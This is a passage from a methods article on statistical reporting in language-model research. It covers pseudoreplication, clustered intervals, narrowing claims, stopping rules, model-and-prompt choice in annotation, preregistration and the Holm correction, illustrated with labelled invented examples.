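These cases can't show how often papers about language models overcount their data. Researchers tend to re-analyse studies that are famous or look suspicious, which makes errors seem common. Authors who publish their own corrections are probably more careful than most, and may be more willing to publish a correction that doesn't change their main result. GSM-Symbolic isn't a clear example of pseudoreplication, because the original paper made its claim without a significance test.

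A failed replication can also be inconclusive, because the test may be too small to detect the original effect. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested five published findings about prompting, using six models and 150 tasks from each of five benchmarks, and found few significant differences. With 150 tasks and accuracy around 80%, a comparison for one model on one benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. One of the techniques, repeating the question before the model answers, improved accuracy by less than 3 points on average in the original study.

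Vaugrante and colleagues also found a result that had been exaggerated by choosing the best wording. A paper on adding emotional phrases to prompts had reported a relative improvement of 115%. They recalculated the improvement from the paper's own results, averaging over all the phrases instead of choosing the best one, and got 4.4% on the same group of tasks.

To measure how common pseudoreplication is, researchers would need a random sample of papers and two people to independently identify the claim and the unit in each, much as Eleftheriou and colleagues did for mouse studies. About 100 papers would be enough to estimate the share with pseudoreplication with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The papers would have to come from separate research projects, since ten papers from one laboratory may repeat the same mistake.

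## Reporting the analysis

Readers can check an analysis only if the researchers publish the numbers that the checks need. The total number of answers isn't enough.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The claim and its independent unit | The same answers can be ample for one claim and amount to a single observation for another. |
| The numbers of models, training seeds, items, variants per item and samples per variant | Each number limits a different kind of claim. |
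| Who or what wrote the variants, how the researchers filtered them and how many they dropped | Variants from one source tend to be alike, and dropping those that don't show the effect exaggerates it. |
| The variable used for clustering, and the number of clusters | Standard errors can be clustered by the wrong variable. |
| The raw difference, with a 95% interval | A p-value doesn't give the size of an effect, and a standardised effect depends on the choice of standard deviation. |
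| The intraclass correlation (ICC), or the variance at each level | Other researchers can use it to calculate the design effect and plan their own studies. |
| The exact model version, the dates of the test and the temperature | Companies change their models, and temperature affects how much answers vary. |

When the same items appear in both conditions, the standard deviation of the effect across items is more useful than the ICC.

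A name such as "ChatGPT" doesn't identify a model, since it has referred to many versions. Some newer models don't let users set a temperature, and researchers who use one should report that. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce published software engineering studies. Of eighteen papers that had used OpenAI's models and shared their materials, only five had shared enough to run, and the attempt didn't fully reproduce the original results of any of the five.

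Error bars need a label that specifies what they show. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI companies often plot one standard error on either side of a score. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to assume it almost always does. Arawjo also quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. If that bootstrap redraws only the answers to each problem, the bars also omit the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

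### One result, reported twice

The test with eight security scenarios could appear in a paper like this:

> AI models refuse fewer requests from security professionals (N = 8,000, p < 0.00001).

An honest report of the same data, with invented details for the model and dates, is longer:

> In March 2026, Model A (February 2026 version, temperature 1.0) answered requests in eight scenarios, each with and without a claim that the user was a security professional. One researcher wrote the scenarios, used one wording for each and dropped none. The model gave 500 answers to each of the 16 prompts, or 8,000 in all. The scenario is the independent unit. The mean refusal rate was 50% without the claim and 45% with it, a change of −5 percentage points (95% interval −16 to +6; paired t-test on eight scenarios, t(7) = −1.06, p = 0.32). The change ranged from −30 to +10 points across scenarios, with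 a standard deviation of 13. The researcher chose the numbers of scenarios and answers in advance and made no other comparisons. The test had 80% power only for changes of about 15 points or more, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

"AI models" became "Model A", with a version and a date, because the researcher tested only one model. "Security professionals" became "users who claimed to be security professionals", because the model could not check their claims.

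This version still gives the number of answers, but it gives the number of scenarios first, and readers can confirm from the degrees of freedom, the 7 in t(7), that the test used scenarios as its data points.

The interval replaces the tiny p-value as the main result. It runs from a large fall in refusals to a small rise, which is more informative than "not significant" and keeps readers from concluding that the claim has no effect. The range and standard deviation show that the results differed between scenarios, and another team can use them to work out how many scenarios a better test would need.

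The sentence about other comparisons matters because a p-value of 0.03 is much weaker evidence if it was the lowest of twenty. Readers can't know about the other nineteen unless the researcher mentions them.

### A table with clusters beside answers

Miller recommends listing the number of clusters beside the number of questions, and reporting a separate confidence interval for the difference between two models. The next table combines Miller's examples, which use invented results for two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought. MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks. Standard errors are in brackets.

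| Test | Answers per model | Clusters | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 5,000 | 65.5% (0.7) | 63.0% (0.7) | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 164 | 83.6% (3.2) | 86.7% (3.0) | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 75.3% (1.6) | 78.0% (1.5) | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 |

The clustered interval in the MGSM row includes zero. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent would give each score a standard error of 0.9 points, and a simple comparison would then favour Dreadnought with a p-value of about 0.03.

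The interval for the difference is also necessary because readers can't reliably judge a difference from two separate error bars. Arawjo notes that when two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, so scores whose intervals overlap slightly can still differ significantly.

A study with several wordings or repeated samples needs a separate column for the number of each. For the security test, the columns would show 8 scenarios, 1 wording per scenario and 500 samples per version.

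### Claims from one model or a few items

The sentence that states the result should cover only what the researcher sampled. These invented examples show how to narrow a claim.

| What the researcher tested | Too broad | Supported by the data |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 100 scenarios | "Language models refuse less often when users claim expertise." | "In scenarios of this kind, Model A refused less often when users claimed expertise." |
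| One model, three scenarios | "Model A trusts experts." | "Model A refused less often in two of the three scenarios and more often in the third." |
| One model trained on bad medical advice, and one on good advice | "Training on bad medical advice makes models dishonest." | "The model trained on bad advice gave false answers to 12% of these questions, and the other model to 3%." |
| One model answering as 2,000 personas | "Most voters oppose the tax." | "Model A opposed the tax in most of its answers as simulated voters." |

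Reporting results in the past tense helps limit the claim to the version tested, because "refuses" suggests that later versions will do the same. Naming the behaviour instead of a human trait also helps. In a worked example, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* measures "self-referential response consistency" and avoids calling it selfhood.

When the data can't support a valid test, as with one template or one trained model per condition, the researcher should describe the results without testing for significance. The report can give the result for every item, along with the average and range. An interval for those items is still valid if its label says that it applies only to them.

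### Adding data until the result is significant

Suppose a researcher tests the data after every 20 new scenarios and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Each test is another chance for a false positive, so even if each test is done correctly and there is no true effect, the researcher will find a significant result about 14% of the time within five tests and about 25% of the time within 20 tests.

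The problem is far worse if the researcher keeps adding samples to the same scenarios and uses a naive test, because the test will nearly always become significant eventually. This is much less likely with a correct test, because the scenario averages hardly change once each scenario has many samples.

A fixed stopping rule prevents both problems. The simplest rule is to choose the numbers of items, wordings and samples before collecting any data. A researcher who wants to check the results along the way can plan the checks and use a stricter significance threshold. With five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.016 for each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%.

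Researchers can also stop collecting data at a chosen level of precision. *A validity-guided workflow* gives the example of repeating a questionnaire until the 95% interval for its average score extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale. This is much safer than stopping at significance, because the width of the interval doesn't depend on whether the result supports the researcher's hypothesis. For a claim about other questions, though, the researcher would have to calculate the interval from the questions rather than the repeats, and add new questions until it was narrow enough.

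### How often the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily researchers can reach a false conclusion by choosing a convenient model or prompt. It covers text annotation, in which a model labels texts and researchers then analyse the labels. For example, a model might label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and a researcher might test whether the Conservatives' share of right-wing sentences is higher than Labour's.

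The team repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

| Wrong conclusion | Hypotheses where at least one combination of model and prompt produced it |
|---|---|
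| A significant difference where the human labels showed none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where the human labels showed one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

With only the seven best models, the first two figures were still 69.7% and 68.1%. These figures show what a researcher could achieve by searching, and they partly reflect the number of combinations to search. In 90 independent attempts, even a perfectly calibrated test would give at least one false positive 99% of the time.

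The results for a single combination chosen without any search are therefore more worrying. Labels from GPT-4o, the most reliable model in the study, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the two kinds of error into an overall risk, which was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, though a summary table in the paper gives 27% and 47%. Random labels would have had a risk of 53%.

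Some of these disagreements are less serious than they sound. The study counted a human result with a p-value of 0.04 as a difference and one with 0.06 as no difference, so changing a few labels could make a correct conclusion wrong. Error rates approached 70% near the significance threshold, but they remained substantial far from it, which suggests that the models made systematic errors as well as random ones.

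The study used models from 2024 and 2025 at a temperature of zero, so it doesn't measure the effect of repeated sampling or the reliability of current models. It is still relevant to repeated sampling, because labelling more texts with one model and prompt would only make a biased result look more certain. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every combination tried, with the full range of results.

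### Preregistration and the Holm correction

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers file before collecting the data. For a test of a language model, it should include the claim, the independent unit, the model and its settings, the prompts, the rules for dropping answers, the stopping rule and the main analysis. Researchers can change the plan, but they should explain why and report the planned analysis alongside the new one.

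Prompts usually need some trial and error, which seems to conflict with a fixed plan. *A validity-guided workflow* solves this by having the researcher first register how they will develop and check the prompts, then register the final experiment once the prompts are ready.

Preregistration is weaker protection in research on AI models than in research on people, because someone can run an entire experiment on a model in an afternoon, see the result and then register it as a prediction. Readers can have more confidence if the researcher or another team writes new scenarios after the registration.

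The plan should also separate the main comparisons from exploratory ones. If there are several main comparisons, the Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive among them at 5% or less. For example, if a researcher tests whether a user's claim of expertise affects four features of a model's answers, the correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next smallest by three, and so on.

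| Feature | p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Warnings | 0.015 | 3 | 0.045 |
| Length | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| Factual errors | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

Three features were significant before the correction, and two are still significant after it. Once one result fails, every result with a larger p-value also fails, even if its own multiplied p-value is under 0.05.

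The Holm correction works only if the researcher counts every test. If the researcher left out four more features with large p-values, the multipliers should start at eight. The corrected p-value would then be 0.032 for refusals and 0.105 for warnings, so only refusals would remain significant. The correction also cannot repair a naive test. Multiplying the security test's p-value of 0.000007 by four, or even by a thousand, would still leave it below 0.05.

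### What current checklists ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper, where authors state whether they report suitable error bars. Under the guidelines, they should explain what variation the bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. Under another item, they should discuss strong assumptions, including independence, and consider whether they used only a few datasets or runs. The checklist has no question about the independent unit, the number of clusters or the ICC.

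An author could therefore follow nearly all of this guidance and still label the security test's error bars "95% intervals for random variation among 8,000 answers, assuming independence". A reviewer could object, because the guidelines require error bars to be "suitably and correctly defined", but would have to notice the clustering without help.

Baltes and 21 colleagues wrote eight guidelines for software engineering, which distinguish requirements from recommendations. The guidelines cover topics such as model versions, prompts, session records, suitable benchmarks and comparison with human judgement. They call for statistical tests "where applicable", but none of the eight headline guidelines mentions clustering.

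*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) has 14 items, each supported by more than two-thirds of an expert panel. The checklist covers the exact model version, the date, the temperature, the number of runs, the prompts and any filtering. It also covers whether the model answered in one continuing chat or in separate calls, which readers need to know to identify clusters by session. But it has no item for the independent unit or the number of clusters.

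Of the four, *A validity-guided workflow* gives the most explicit guidance on clustering. It requires researchers to report the unit of analysis, the clustering method, the number of clusters, the ICC, the stopping rule and the plan for multiple tests. Its sample code should be used with care, though, because the mixed model has random intercepts but no random slopes. A note below the code advises adding slopes where the effect may vary. If the software can't fit that model, the note allows researchers to drop the slopes, although a paired test would be safer.

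### A short report for exploratory work

Some researchers object that such lists have grown too long. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, whose questions about error bars became more detailed in 2023 and again in 2024. Recht still thinks it is worth checking whether a result is stable.

The objection is reasonable for exploratory work. Someone who tries thirty ideas in a week can't preregister each one, and a long form may encourage people to fill it in without thinking. Fuller reporting also doesn't guarantee better analysis, as the audit of mouse studies found.

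But exploratory work doesn't need a significance test, and most of the list exists to support one. Without a test, a few lines are enough:

> This analysis was exploratory. In March 2026, we tested Model A (February 2026 version, temperature 1.0) on eight scenarios with one wording each and collected 500 answers per version. Refusals changed by −5 points on average and by −30 to +10 points in individual scenarios. We made no other comparisons.

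The researcher can also share a file with one row per answer and columns for the model, scenario, wording, condition and score, which test software usually records anyway. Other people can use the file to calculate the ICC, the clustered standard error and the confidence interval. If the answers contain dangerous information, the researcher can leave out the text and share only the scores and labels.

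If the result later becomes the basis for a general claim, the researcher should test it on new scenarios and report that test in full.
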